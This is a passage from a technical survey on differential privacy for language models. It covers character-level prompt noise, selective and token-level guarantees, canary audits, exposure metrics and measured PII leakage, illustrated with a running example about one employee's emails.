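Restoration helped the classifier trained on original emails, probably because the restored text looked more like its training data. It did not help the classifier trained on processed emails, which was stronger at every setting. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that the data owner run the restoration before releasing anything. This does not weaken the formal privacy guarantee, since the language model receives only the noisy text. Restoration lowered the best result in the table from 20.9% to 12.7% at ε = 1, though the improvement was small at ε = 20.

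The perturbation clearly made senders harder to identify, even though an ε of 77 per email guarantees almost no privacy. The study showed this protection only against particular attacks, and a better attack could remove it. The four language models in the study are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. On the other hand, the Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make restoration look more effective than it would be on private email.

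### Noise on single characters

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting*, object that word replacement treats every token as equally sensitive, so it ruins ordinary words along with private ones. The method in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026), like word replacement, adds noise everywhere, but it relies on a language model to repair the ordinary words. Before a prompt is sent to a chatbot, the user's device keeps each character with probability e^ε / (93 + e^ε) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 printable characters. The chatbot then restores what it can and carries out the task. A reader can still recognize "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" as "Please call a doctor", but a garbled surname could have been any of several names.

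In a test on 1,304 medical records, the sensitive words included names, addresses and phone numbers. At ε = 5.5 per character, GPT-4o mini correctly restored 70% of the ordinary words but only 18% of the sensitive ones. The 18% is close to the rate expected for random strings, which survive only when the noise changes none of their characters. The useful range of ε is narrow, since at 4 the model restored 5% of the ordinary words and almost none of the sensitive ones, while at 6.5 it restored 89% of the ordinary words and 64% of the sensitive ones.

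A word's total ε is its length times the ε per character, so a six-letter word at ε = 5.5 per character has a total ε of 33. Even a random string gets limited protection at this setting, because each character stays the same 72% of the time. The office alarm code in Ruth's email, 4471, would stay intact 28% of the time. In another 42% of cases only one digit would change, usually to a letter or symbol, which would show an attacker which digit was missing and leave about ten codes to try. A test that counts only exact restorations misses this kind of partial leak.

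Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a list of patients or employees could match a damaged name against it. They also recommend choosing ε by testing against a strong model, which GPT-4o mini no longer is. A more basic problem for Ruth is that the method deliberately makes common words easy to recover, on the assumption that they are rarely sensitive, and she described her illness in common words.

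### Single tokens in model training

If the company trains on the original emails with DP-SGD, it does not need a separate method to protect individual tokens. Suppose someone changes only "Monday" to "Tuesday" in Ruth's first email. Each word is one token, so the two datasets differ in a single training sequence. If the privacy accounting covers replacing one sequence with another, the reported ε and δ apply directly to the changed token.

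If the accounting covers adding or removing a sequence, the change takes two steps. Removing the sequence with "Monday" gives a dataset that neighbours the original, and adding the sequence with "Tuesday" gives a neighbour of that one. By group privacy, the guarantee for the changed token is

(2ε, (1 + e^ε) · δ)

VaultGemma's guarantee covers blanking out a sequence, so for a changed token its ε of 2 becomes at most 4 and its δ becomes at most 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These bounds are the same whether one token in the sequence changes or all 1,024 do.

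The argument requires the correction to leave the rest of the data in place. If the software joins all the emails into one stream and cuts it every 1,024 tokens, a token added by Ruth's correction shifts everything after it by one place. Every later sequence then changes too, so the guarantee for a single sequence no longer covers the difference. Starting each email in a new sequence and padding the unused space prevents this.

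Although a token is a much smaller unit than a whole sequence, hiding a change to one token can require enough noise to cover many terms of the training loss. The loss is a sum with one term per position. The token at position i is the word to be predicted there, but it is also part of the context at every later position, so changing it can alter every term from i to the end of the sequence. In a sequence of n tokens, that is n − i + 1 terms. If an engineer clips the gradient of each term to a length c, a change in one term moves the sum of the gradients by at most 2c, but a change to the token can move it by as much as 2c(n − i + 1). Noise that hides only a change in one term may therefore not be enough to protect the token.

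Changing the first word of "Chemotherapy starts on Monday" to "Training" changes what the model has to predict at the first position and the context from which it predicts "starts", "on" and "Monday". In a model with one parameter and c = 1, all four gradients could in the worst case go from +1 to −1. Their sum would move from 4 to −4, a change of 8, although the engineer allowed for 2. For the first token of a 1,024-token sequence, the possible change is 1,024 times what the engineer allowed for, and only the last token gets the intended protection.

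In practice, a single word probably has little effect on most predictions far away from it, but differential privacy has to hold in the worst case. Adding enough noise for a change of 2cn would restore the guarantee, but clipping the whole sequence to length cn requires the same amount. Less noise would be enough if the model could see only the previous k tokens, because a changed token could then alter at most k + 1 terms. With a small k, however, the model would be much worse at predicting text.

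### What a per-token epsilon means for the author

Suppose the company tells Ruth that ε is 1 per token, with a negligible δ. If this is the ordinary ε, someone who knows the rest of her email and considers "Monday" and "Tuesday" equally likely cannot become more than 73% sure of either word. If it is a metric ε, she also needs to know the distance between the two words to calculate the limit.

This limit applies only when the rest of the email would read the same whichever starting day she gave. If she also wrote on Tuesday that her treatment had started "yesterday", changing the starting day would mean changing the email in at least two places. The exponent in the bound then doubles, and an attacker could become 88% sure. The guarantee for the whole email depends on how many words could have been different, and by 77 words it offers almost no protection.

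A guarantee with a larger ε can therefore protect Ruth better. If the company trained with VaultGemma's guarantee and her 77-word email fitted into one sequence, an ε of 4 would apply to the entire email as well as to any single token in it. An attacker undecided between two complete versions of the email could then become at most about 98% sure. That is weak protection, but an ε of 1 that covers only one token at a time allows a likelihood ratio of 10³³ for the same email. To interpret ε, Ruth has to know how much of her text can change before the stated value no longer applies.

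## Protecting only the tokens judged sensitive

Most words in an email reveal nothing private. In "The alarm code is 4471", only the digits are secret, so adding noise to the other words reduces accuracy without protecting anyone. A developer who could tell which tokens were secret would need to add noise only to those.

### Selective differential privacy

Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, formalise this idea with a policy function F that marks each token in a record as sensitive (0) or public (1). If F marks only digits as sensitive, it maps "The alarm code is 4471" to 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with one entry for each digit. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the sensitive tokens of one record. Changing "My ID is 123" to "My ID is 456" produces a neighbouring dataset, but changing "Hello there" to "Hi there" does not.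 A training procedure satisfies selective differential privacy if it meets the usual (ε, δ) condition for all such neighbours.

The definition as printed does not require the unmarked tokens to match, but the guarantee would fail without that condition because training uses those tokens without noise.

The training method, Selective-DPSGD, works on recurrent networks. These read text one token at a time and store what they have read so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Training has five steps:

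1. Apply F to a batch of text and cut each sequence into alternating runs of public and marked tokens.
2. For a public run, update the model with ordinary gradient descent.
3. For a marked run, update the model with DP-SGD.
4. Clip the hidden state at the end of the marked run and add noise to it.
5. Continue with the next public run from the noisy hidden state.

Step 4 is necessary because a token also affects predictions at later positions. Without it, the hidden state would carry the alarm code into the next public update, which adds no noise. The prediction just before the code also counts as private, since its loss depends on the code's first digit.

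Shi and colleagues tested the method on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and treated every digit as secret. Digits made up 2.8% of the tokens. A small recurrent model had a perplexity of 61 without privacy, 306 with DP-SGD and 160 with the selective method. Both private models had an ε of about 4.9. In simulated customer-service dialogues, 18.3% of the tokens were sensitive, and the selective method reduced perplexity only from 11.8 to 10.4.

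Shi and colleagues compared the selective method with DP-SGD at similar values of ε, which they considered comparable because both limit what an attacker can learn about the sensitive tokens. A year later, in *Just Fine-tune Twice*, Shi, Shea and colleagues (2022) called the values incomparable. The earlier view is reasonable for the digits alone, but DP-SGD also protects the other 97% of the tokens. The selective method achieves its lower perplexity by giving up that protection.

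Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no single hidden state to add noise to, because each position draws directly on all the earlier ones. The 2022 method avoids this problem by fine-tuning twice. The developer first replaces the marked tokens with placeholders and trains on the redacted text in the ordinary way, then trains on the original text with DP-SGD. If the redaction removes every sensitive token, the first stage reveals nothing about them, so the whole procedure has a selective guarantee with the second stage's ε and δ.

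### Deciding which tokens are sensitive

A policy function can be as simple as a search for digits. Named-entity recognition software is more flexible and labels names, such as those of people, places and organizations. Shi and colleagues built four detectors from standard language-processing software, each marking more of the text than the one before. The table shows the results for a small GPT-2 model on WikiText-2. The model's perplexity was 20.5 without privacy and 27.1 with DP-SGD at ε = 2.58.

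| Tokens marked | Share of tokens | Perplexity after redaction only | Perplexity after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, organizations, dates and locations | 11.3% | 22.5 | 21.9 |
| All 18 entity types the software recognizes | 16.4% | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Also pronouns, proper nouns, subjects and objects | 34.8% | 37.9 | 25.6 |
| Also verbs | 45.0% | 54.3 | 27.2 |

Marking sensitive tokens carefully removes most of the benefit of protecting only those tokens. On a set of customer-service dialogues, the third detector marked 22% of the tokens, and the two-stage model had a perplexity of 8.8, slightly worse than the 8.3 of plain DP-SGD. Shi and colleagues point out that the placeholders disrupt the model, and that DP-SGD did much worse with the same placeholders.

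Another approach treats rare words as sensitive. Yue and colleagues use it in SanText+, a selective version of their word-replacement method. They count how often each word occurs in a reference corpus and mark the least frequent 90% of the vocabulary. The unmarked 10% includes nearly all words like "the" and "of". SanText+ replaces each marked word with one drawn from the marked vocabulary, which may be the same word. It keeps each unmarked word with 70% probability and otherwise replaces it with a marked one, so any unmarked word in the output is certain to be the original. In the film-review test at ε = 1, the classifier's accuracy rose from 51% with SanText to 78% with SanText+. At ε = 3, the difference was about one percentage point.

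Under this rule, the same word can be sensitive in one corpus and public in another. Yue and colleagues note that "breast cancer" becomes non-sensitive among breast-cancer patients, and they count this as an advantage over a fixed list of common words. The term does not distinguish between members of a patients' forum if they all have the disease, but it is rare in a company's email and could single out one employee there. However, frequency in a corpus measures how much a word reveals to someone who already knows who is in it, and an employer who reads the forum may not know that an employee posts there. If her posts also mention her job and her town, the employer would learn from them that she has breast cancer, even though the term is common on the forum.

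Language models can also judge sensitivity. Etuk and Matrawy (2025), in *SA-ADP*, use one to find personal details and then score each type of detail:

score = 0.4 × rarity + 0.3 × linkability + 0.3 × legal protection

Etuk and Matrawy score each type of detail on its rarity, whether it can be linked to other details, and whether privacy law covers it. Rarity is one minus the type's share of all the details found. A language model sets each of the other two terms to 0 or 1. If phone numbers make up a tenth of the details and meet both conditions, they score 0.96. Tokens that score above 0.5 get a noise level of 3, those with lower scores get 2, and tokens without a score get none. Etuk and Matrawy report an ε of 0.19 on customer-service dialogues, compared with 0.94 for DP-SGD at noise level 3. But a text with no scored tokens gets no noise, so 0.19 cannot be a guarantee for whole records.

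People can check the software's decisions, but Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) observe in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* that human annotators are often unsure what counts as sensitive. They also point out that anyone with a perfect detector could redact the secrets and get ε = 0 without adding noise. Shi and colleagues answer that the model learns nothing from redacted tokens, whereas noisy training could teach it, for example, the format of a social security number without the number itself.

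### Confidential training with an imperfect detector

Zhao and colleagues assume that the detector will miss some secrets. Their definition compares a dataset that contains a secret with one that has a placeholder instead, and requires the models trained on them to be hard to tell apart, with the usual ε and δ. This protects the secret's content but doesn't hide that there was a secret.

Their method, confidentially redacted training, takes a corpus and two detectors, an ordinary one and a more cautious one that should miss almost nothing:

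1. Replace every repeat of a sentence with a placeholder.
2. Redact whatever the ordinary detector marks.
3. Put every sentence that contains a placeholder, or that the cautious detector flags, into a private set, and the rest into a public set.
4. In each pass through the data, train on the public set with ordinary gradient descent and on the private set with DP-SGD.

A secret that the ordinary detector finds has an ε of 0, because it is removed before training starts. A secret that only the cautious detector catches has the ε of DP-SGD. If the developer has no good cautious detector, they can put every sentence into the private set, but this adds noise to all the training.

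Zhao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a secret drawn at random from a known distribution. If the ordinary detector misses a fraction γ of such secrets, ε falls to

ln(1 + γ · (e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and a miss rate of 10%, the formula gives a reduced ε of 0.16, and a δ ten times smaller if the cautious detector misses nothing. Zhao and colleagues report 0.12 for an unchanged δ. The reduced ε is an average over secrets that the detector finds and secrets that it misses. If the detector always misses an unusual surname, for example, the person with that surname has an ε of 1 against an attacker who knows this.

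To test the method, the team planted ten six-digit ID numbers in the training text, 20 times each, and had the detector miss up to half of the secrets. They measured exposure, which depends on the true number's rank when the model orders all million possibilities by likelihood:

exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank)

Exposure is 19.9 when the secret ranks first among the candidates and 1 when it ranks in the middle. Confidential training kept exposure close to 0 at every miss rate. With Selective-DPSGD, once the detector missed anything, exposure rose about as high as it did in training without any privacy protection. The test favors confidential training, which removes repeated sentences and so leaves only one of the secret's 20 copies. This would not work for a secret repeated in different words.

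### Adaptive token weighting

Adaptive token-weighted differential privacy, or ATDP, is a short extra round of training for a model that has already been fine-tuned. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, start with the model, its training text and the most inclusive of the four detectors described above. People check a 1% sample of the sentences in each pass, and GPT-4o checks the same sample. The training then works as follows:

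1. Give marked tokens and very common function words a weight of 1, and all other tokens a weight of about 0.2.
2. Multiply each token's gradient by its weight and add up the results for each record.
3. Clip each record's total, add noise to the batch and update the model.
4. Raise the noise level with each pass, and reset it when it reaches a ceiling.

The formal guarantee is ordinary differential privacy for whole records. It covers only this noisy round and gives marked tokens no extra protection. Every parameter gets noise of the same size, although Yu and colleagues describe the noise as falling mainly on the parameters that store secrets. The weights only give marked tokens a larger share of the gradient, which by itself would make the model learn more about them. Any claim that these tokens are better protected therefore depends on measurements. The table shows the results for a small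 GPT-2 model on WikiText-2, with a planted ID number.

| Training | Perplexity | Exposure | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.5 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then ATDP | 21.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Redacted fine-tuning, then ATDP | 22.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Shi and colleagues' two stages | 23.5 | 2.8 | 40.6 |
| DP-SGD | 27.1 | 1.4 | 40 |

ATDP needs much less computation than the other private methods, and it reduces memorization. The planted number ranked about 3,800th among the million possibilities after ordinary fine-tuning and about 127,000th after ATDP. But Yu and colleagues assumed that the detector had marked the number correctly. The protection was also weaker for a larger model trained on customer-service dialogues, where exposure fell from 19.9 to 12.9. That left the true number ranked about 135th, so an attacker who could check guesses would soon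 find it.

Yu and colleagues list an ε below 2.58 for redacted fine-tuning followed by ATDP. This guarantee cannot cover the whole record, because the first stage trains on the record's unmarked words without noise. If the first stage is ordinary fine-tuning instead, even the marked tokens have no formal guarantee, and the paper lists no ε.

### Marked tokens in a prompt

A model can also reveal text that it reads in a prompt, such as a patient's file. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, limit how much marked tokens in a prompt can influence the output. The input is a document whose sensitive tokens someone has sorted into groups, such as names and dates, along with an instruction to paraphrase it. For each word of the paraphrase, the method does the following:

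1. Run the model on a public version of the document, with blanks in place of all the marked tokens.
2. Run it again for each group, with only that group filled in.
3. Mix each of these predictions with the public one, using as much of the private prediction as a fixed limit on the difference from the public one allows.
4. Average the mixtures and draw the next token from the result.

If the limit is β, there are m groups and the paraphrase has T tokens, then each group has a guarantee of

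ε = T · ln((m − 1 + e^(4β)) / m) + ln(1/δ)

The privacy loss grows with the length of the paraphrase. The last term alone is 6.9 at the δ of 0.001 that Thareja and colleagues use. They report ε values from 16 to 66. Even an ε of 16 allows a likelihood ratio of nearly 9 million, so the formal guarantee is weak.

The results of the attacks were more encouraging. The team used court cases in which people had marked the personal details by hand. For each missing detail, the attacker chose from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table shows the results of the attack that worked best overall.

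| Text the model paraphrased | Perplexity | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Original document | 1.03 | 63% |
| Document without the marked tokens | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |

DP-Fusion protected the marked details about as well as deleting them, but it was hardly more useful. The loosest setting closed only about 8% of the gap in perplexity between deletion and the original document. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this setting was rated as keeping more information than deletion in 56% of comparisons. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit for documents with more sensitive content.

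The method protects the details from people who read the paraphrase, but whoever runs the model sees the whole document. *STAMP* (2026) addresses the case where users do not trust the operator and must alter their text before sending it.

### When unmarked words identify someone

None of these methods gives unmarked tokens the same protection as marked ones. Maratkhan (2023), in *Selective Metric Differential Privacy for Language Models*, says so explicitly about a method that applies embedding perturbation only to marked words. On WikiText-2 at ε = 29, a model trained on text with only the digits perturbed had a perplexity of 25.1, compared with 27.2 when the method perturbed every word and 22.6 with no privacy. The method also leaves marked words unchanged if they are missing from the embedding.

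Suppose Owen writes to Karl: "A tax adviser on my team has cancer, so could you take her clients while she is away?" The email contains no name, date, place or number, so a named-entity detector marks nothing. Four of the company's 300 employees are tax advisers, and Ruth is the only woman among them. Anyone with a staff list can therefore identify her from the words "tax adviser" and "her".

Selective differential privacy allows a model to memorize this email word for word, whatever the value of ε, because the email contains no marked tokens that could differ between neighbouring datasets. Confidential training would put it in the public set unless the cautious detector flagged it. DP-Fusion would include every word of it in the public version. Its test on court cases also suggests that context can reveal marked details. Even after the team deleted those details, the attacker identified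 them more often than random guessing would, although some candidates may have been more plausible than others.

Shi and colleagues reply that redaction has the same weakness, and that a policy function can mark whole sentences. They also suggest adding light noise in the first stage of their two-stage method to protect secrets the detector missed. They checked small samples by hand and estimated that the second of their four detectors missed sensitive tokens amounting to 0.4% to 0.7% of WikiText-2. With enough noise to account for that miss rate, perplexity was 25.2, better than 27.1 for DP-SGD, at an estimated ε of 2.7 to 2.9. When they assumed the detector had missed every sensitive token, perplexity was 26.6. In a separate test with a planted ID number that the detector deliberately missed, light noise kept exposure low.

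This addresses the detector's mistakes well, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ε is only an estimate. It is less convincing when the policy itself is too narrow. Someone checking Owen's email for missed names and dates would find none, so the email would not raise the estimated miss rate. Light noise would give its words some protection, but the reported ε would not apply to them.

The broader policy of the third of the four detectors would help in this case, because it marks pronouns, subjects and objects, including "adviser", "her" and "cancer". But it would not hide "divorced" in "Did you hear Alice is getting divorced?", only "Alice". The fourth detector hides both words, but only because the software mislabels the adjective "divorced" as a verb. Marking every word that might help to identify someone would mean marking nearly all of the text, and once every token is marked,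 selective differential privacy is the same as ordinary differential privacy for the whole record.

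## Measuring the risk to a single record

The ε of a training run is the same for every record it covers. If the company trains on its staff's email with an ε of 4 per email, the same limit applies to Ruth's message about her chemotherapy and to an out-of-office reply that hundreds of her colleagues sent in the same words. The actual risk to Ruth's message is much greater, because one more copy of the reply makes almost no difference to the model. ε has to hold for every possible dataset, record and output, so it can't show which records are at risk. To find out, researchers have to calculate or measure how much difference a particular record made.

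### Privacy loss once the output is known

Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, do this for text that a model reads in a prompt. They treat the text as a dataset D = (d₁, …, d_N) in which every token is a record. Instead of a limit that covers every text, token and output, they calculate the loss for one text, one token dᵢ and the output o that the model actually produced:

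loss = | ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D without dᵢ) = o] ) |

The technical name is ex-post per-instance privacy loss, "ex-post" because its value depends on the output.

Suppose a chatbot has Ruth's email in its prompt and someone asks when her treatment starts. The chatbot answers "Monday" with probability 0.90 if the email includes the word "Monday", and with probability 0.15 if that word is removed. When the answer is "Monday", the privacy loss for that word is ln(0.90/0.15), or about 1.8. The probability of answering "Tuesday" is 0.02 with the word and 0.15 without it, so the loss for that answer is about 2.0. A guarantee for this chatbot has to cover both answers, so it would need an ε of at least 2.0. For a filler word in the answer, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.78, the loss would be only 0.03.

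For a longer answer, Flemings and colleagues add up the losses of its tokens. The total can overstate the loss for the whole answer because each token's loss is an absolute value, so an increase in one token's probability does not cancel a decrease in another's. The same calculation works for removing several consecutive tokens or the whole document.

The paper's only example with single tokens is a news article in which a politician asks Japan's defence minister about aliens. When Llama 3 8B was about to generate "UFO", the most influential token was "UFO" in the article. Words related to Japan also had a strong influence, but "flying" and "object" did not, so a reader could not easily have guessed which words mattered.

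The more systematic tests used runs of 4 to 128 tokens from 100 biomedical texts. Longer runs had a larger peak influence, and runs near the start of the text had more influence than later ones. The first ten or so tokens of the answer depended most on the prompt. Flemings and colleagues suggest placing sensitive passages near the end. That may reduce their average influence, but it sets no limit on the loss, and a direct question about the alarm code could still get the model to output it.

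The formula is much harder to apply to training data, because M would be the whole training run and o would be the finished model. Nobody can directly calculate the probability that training produces exactly those billions of parameters, so researchers look for traces of a record in the model's predictions.

### Memory and context

A membership inference test is meant to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The simplest version calculates the model's loss on the record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is low. But the loss can also be low because the text is ordinary. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that a good model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if the second phrase was in its training data and the first was not.

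The same problem arises within a sentence. Suppose Ruth's email contains "The alarm code is 4471". A model trained on the email might give "is" a probability of 0.90 and each digit 0.50, while a model trained without it might give "is" 0.88 and each digit 0.10. The word "is" has the highest probability in both models, but it is almost no evidence of memorization, because the context makes it likely even without the email. Each digit is five times as likely in the model trained on the email, and the four digits together are 625 times as likely. A useful test therefore compares a token's probability with what it would have been without the record.

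Flemings and colleagues show how a test can go wrong without this comparison. They gave biomedical abstracts to two models with 1.3 billion parameters each, GPT-Neo, which had trained on such abstracts, and OPT, which had not. Of 1,000 answers from each model, 54 of GPT-Neo's and 47 of OPT's copied at least half their tokens from the abstract, which suggests that GPT-Neo leaked slightly more of the prompt. But removing the abstract affected GPT-Neo less, with an average loss of 38.8 compared with 45.7 for OPT, probably because GPT-Neo could supply some of the text from its training. Flemings and colleagues warn that a lower loss does not make the abstracts safer, since the same information may leak from the training data instead.

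### Exposure

When a secret has a known format, researchers can compare it with all the other values it might have had. Exposure, the measure used in the tests with planted ID numbers, makes this comparison. Carlini and colleagues introduced it as the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates minus the base-2 logarithm of the true secret's rank among them.

In one test, researchers planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of financial news and trained a recurrent network on it. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model ranked the planted one first. Its exposure was therefore log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or 29.9 bits, the highest possible value.

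Without the model, an attacker would need about 500 million guesses on average to find the number, but following the model's ranking takes only one. The model therefore reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 2^28.9. Exposure is that exponent plus 1, so it equals 1 when the model doesn't reduce the number of guesses.

The network gave the planted number about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. But a user who typed "The random number is" and accepted the most likely character each time would not have seen the planted number, because it starts with 2 and the most likely first digit was 0. High exposure means that an attacker can find the secret by searching systematically. Withstanding such a search is a more demanding test of privacy than whether someone might come across the secret by accident.

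Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets in the emails of Enron employees. For each employee who had sent a credit card or social security number, they trained a separate recurrent network on that person's emails. They extracted three of the ten numbers: two credit card numbers and one social security number. The other five social security numbers had exposures between 10 and 22. With a billion candidates, an exposure of 22 means a rank of about 240, so an attacker who could check guesses would soon have found that number. An exposure of 10 means a rank close to a million.

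This test is now mainly of historical interest. Each network was trained on only a few megabytes of one person's text, so the success rate does not apply to a large model trained on many people's email. But the test did show that models memorize naturally occurring secrets as well as ones that researchers plant.

The same team measured how exposure changed under DP-SGD. Without privacy protection, a planted nine-digit number had an estimated exposure of 31.0, slightly above the true maximum because the team estimated ranks from a fitted curve. With DP-SGD, exposure was 1.1 at ε = 0.65, 2.1 at ε = 89, and only 2.8 at an ε of one billion, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. But low exposure for one planted number does not rule out a better attack or a more vulnerable record.

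### Audits with canaries

The planted number is an example of a canary, an artificial record that researchers add to the training data to see how much the model reveals about that record. Canaries make a fair membership test possible. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, cite evidence that earlier tests on language models often succeeded only because the texts inside and outside the training data were of different kinds. Choosing at random which canaries go into the training data removes that difference.

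An audit uses the success rate of a membership test to set a lower limit on ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 73% of the time, so a much higher success rate over many canaries shows that ε is above 1. The training proof gives an upper limit, and the true ε lies between the two. An audit result above the proven limit would reveal a mistake in the proof or the software.

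Panda and colleagues generated 1,000 canaries and inserted a random half of them into the training data. Each canary consisted of some text followed by a secret, usually a single token. Earlier auditors had used random tokens as secrets, but Panda and colleagues got the best results on average with tokens newly added to the vocabulary, which occur nowhere else in the data. When they trained Qwen2.5 0.5B without privacy protection and set the false positive rate at 1%, the attacker detected 49.6% of the inserted canaries with new tokens and 4.2% with random tokens.

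They then trained GPT-2 with a proven ε of 4. The attacker saw only the finished model's probabilities and made 100 guesses. Averaged over four training setups, the audit showed with 95% confidence that ε was at least 0.97 with new tokens, but only 0.09 with random ones. Measuring an ε of 1 requires about 81 correct guesses out of 100. Even 100 correct guesses would have given only 2.99 at 99% confidence. Part of the gap between 1 and 4 therefore comes from the design of the test, and the rest may come from a weak attack or from a proof that sets ε higher than necessary.

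The audit worked only under favourable conditions. Each canary appeared about 100 times during training. When each appeared about ten times, with enough noise to keep the proven ε at 4, the measured ε was 0.91, and it fell to 0 when each appeared about once. The measured ε was also 0 when the model was trained to predict the whole canary, as it would be in pre-training, instead of only the secret at the end. An audit that finds nothing may have been too weak to detect a leak.

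In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used canaries that look more like real records. They asked a language model to invent emails from an energy company around the year 2000 and raised its temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 0.8, the model wrote a plausible email about a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0, the text started normally and then broke down into fragments from several languages.

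For each type of canary, the team made 6,000 examples, inserted 3,000 into about 466,000 Enron emails and held back the other 3,000 for comparison. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the emails without differential privacy and gave each canary c a score:

score = ln Pr(c after fine-tuning) − ln Pr(c before fine-tuning)

Subtracting the earlier probability removes most of the effect of ordinary, predictable wording. When the data contained ten copies of each canary, the score perfectly separated inserted canaries from held-back ones for some of the high-temperature types.

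A company might keep such a model private and release only artificial emails it generates. To test this, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails, trained a second model on them and looked for the original canaries in the second model. The table shows how many inserted canaries they detected at a false positive rate of 1%. Guessing would also detect 1% of them. The older test counts pairs of adjacent tokens in the generated emails.

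| Type of canary | Older test, 10 copies | Second model, 10 copies | Second model, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented emails, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Invented emails, temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% | Not tested |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | Not tested |

The second model shows that the artificial emails carried clear traces of text repeated ten times and much weaker traces of text repeated three times. With the older test, the company would have concluded that the emails were safe to release. The team repeated canaries to imitate secrets that a small group shares, so the results are more relevant to Ruth's illness, which comes up in several emails, than to an alarm code she mentions once.

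In a smaller experiment, Mitchell and colleagues included each canary once and trained Gemma 3 1B by DP-SGD with very little noise. They measured leakage by μ, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1 that would be as hard to tell apart as the two sets of canaries. They consider a μ above 1.35 concerning because an attacker can then detect 75% of inserted canaries with a 25% false positive rate. The formal limit on μ was about 13,000, or 572 under a more realistic assumption about how often training used each record. Only the invented emails gave a measured μ above 1.35. An auditor using only the older types of canary would therefore have missed the problem, and could not have told from the formal limit whether the leak was slight or total.

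### Different leakage at the same epsilon

Even if measured risk is often far below the bound, it is unsafe to measure it once for a given ε and rely on the result. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show why in *Empirical Privacy Variance*. They fine-tuned many copies of the same model on the same data with the same ε and δ, varying only the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. For each combination, they chose the noise that gave the required ε. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in prediction.

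One set of experiments used invented author profiles, with each author's genre as the secret. Under the same formal guarantee of ε = 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B named the right genre for more than 80% of the profiles, while others did so for very few. Larger models, larger datasets and higher values of ε all increased these differences.

Raising any of the three settings tended to increase leakage, and for the same proportional increase, the learning rate had the largest effect. Guides to private training recommend these same changes to improve predictions. Hu and colleagues found less leakage with larger batches and fewer steps for a fixed amount of computation, and also with a lower learning rate and proportionally more computation. A regulator who tests one model at ε = 4 and finds little leakage therefore cannot assume that every other model with an ε of 4 or less is as safe.

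Hu and colleagues audited their models with Panda and colleagues' method, but the results did not explain the differences. The correlation between the audited ε and the leakage of secrets was only −0.13. The audited ε was much more closely related to how well the model predicted text. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the audit was too weak to find the true ε or a model's tendency to repeat secrets depends on something that ε does not capture.

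The choice of secrets limits what the Enron part of the study shows about single records. The team searched for the most frequent long strings in the 33,508 training emails and kept as secrets 13 that a non-private model had memorized. Three are signatures with phone numbers, five are forwarding headers and five are lists of recipients. The rarest occurs in 24 emails and the most common in 925, but the privacy guarantee covers one email at a time. Even at ε = 1, the lowest value in the study, the group privacy formula gives no guarantee for a string that occurs in 24 emails, because the formula's δ term is far above 1.

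Hu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but say it matters less for them, because they compare models with one another and do not judge whether a given ε is sufficient. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but each genre also appears in more than one record, so neither dataset tests a secret confined to a single record. The study shows that ε is a poor guide to the leakage of repeated strings, for which a per-email ε guarantees very little protection.

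### Personal details under sentence-level protection

Repetition also helps to explain an earlier result on personal details. Lukas, Salem and colleagues, in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They used entity-recognition software to find names, addresses and similar details in the text, and tried three attacks:

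- **Extraction:** the attacker knows nothing about the training data, generates a large amount of text and collects the personal details in it.
- **Reconstruction:** the attacker has a sentence with one detail missing, such as "In May 2022, [MASK] had chemotherapy at LHS", and tries to fill the gap.
- **Inference:** the attacker also has a list of candidates for the gap and picks the one that the model finds most likely.

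Sentence-level differential privacy with ε = 8 greatly reduced the leakage, but about 3% of the personal details still leaked. This is consistent with the guarantee, because ε = 8 gives weak protection even to a single sentence, and weaker protection to a name that appears in many sentences.

Lukas and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing the person who contributed a text from the person it describes. When several people write about the same fact, as with Ruth's illness, protecting each contributor does not protect the person they describe.

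The harm from a leaked detail also depends on the rest of the dataset. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a model trained on notes from cancer patients, where a name alone reveals that the person had cancer. The same name from a model trained on a company's email might reveal only where the person works. Neither ε nor exposure reflects this difference, because both concern how easily an attacker can learn a detail, not how much harm the leak would do.

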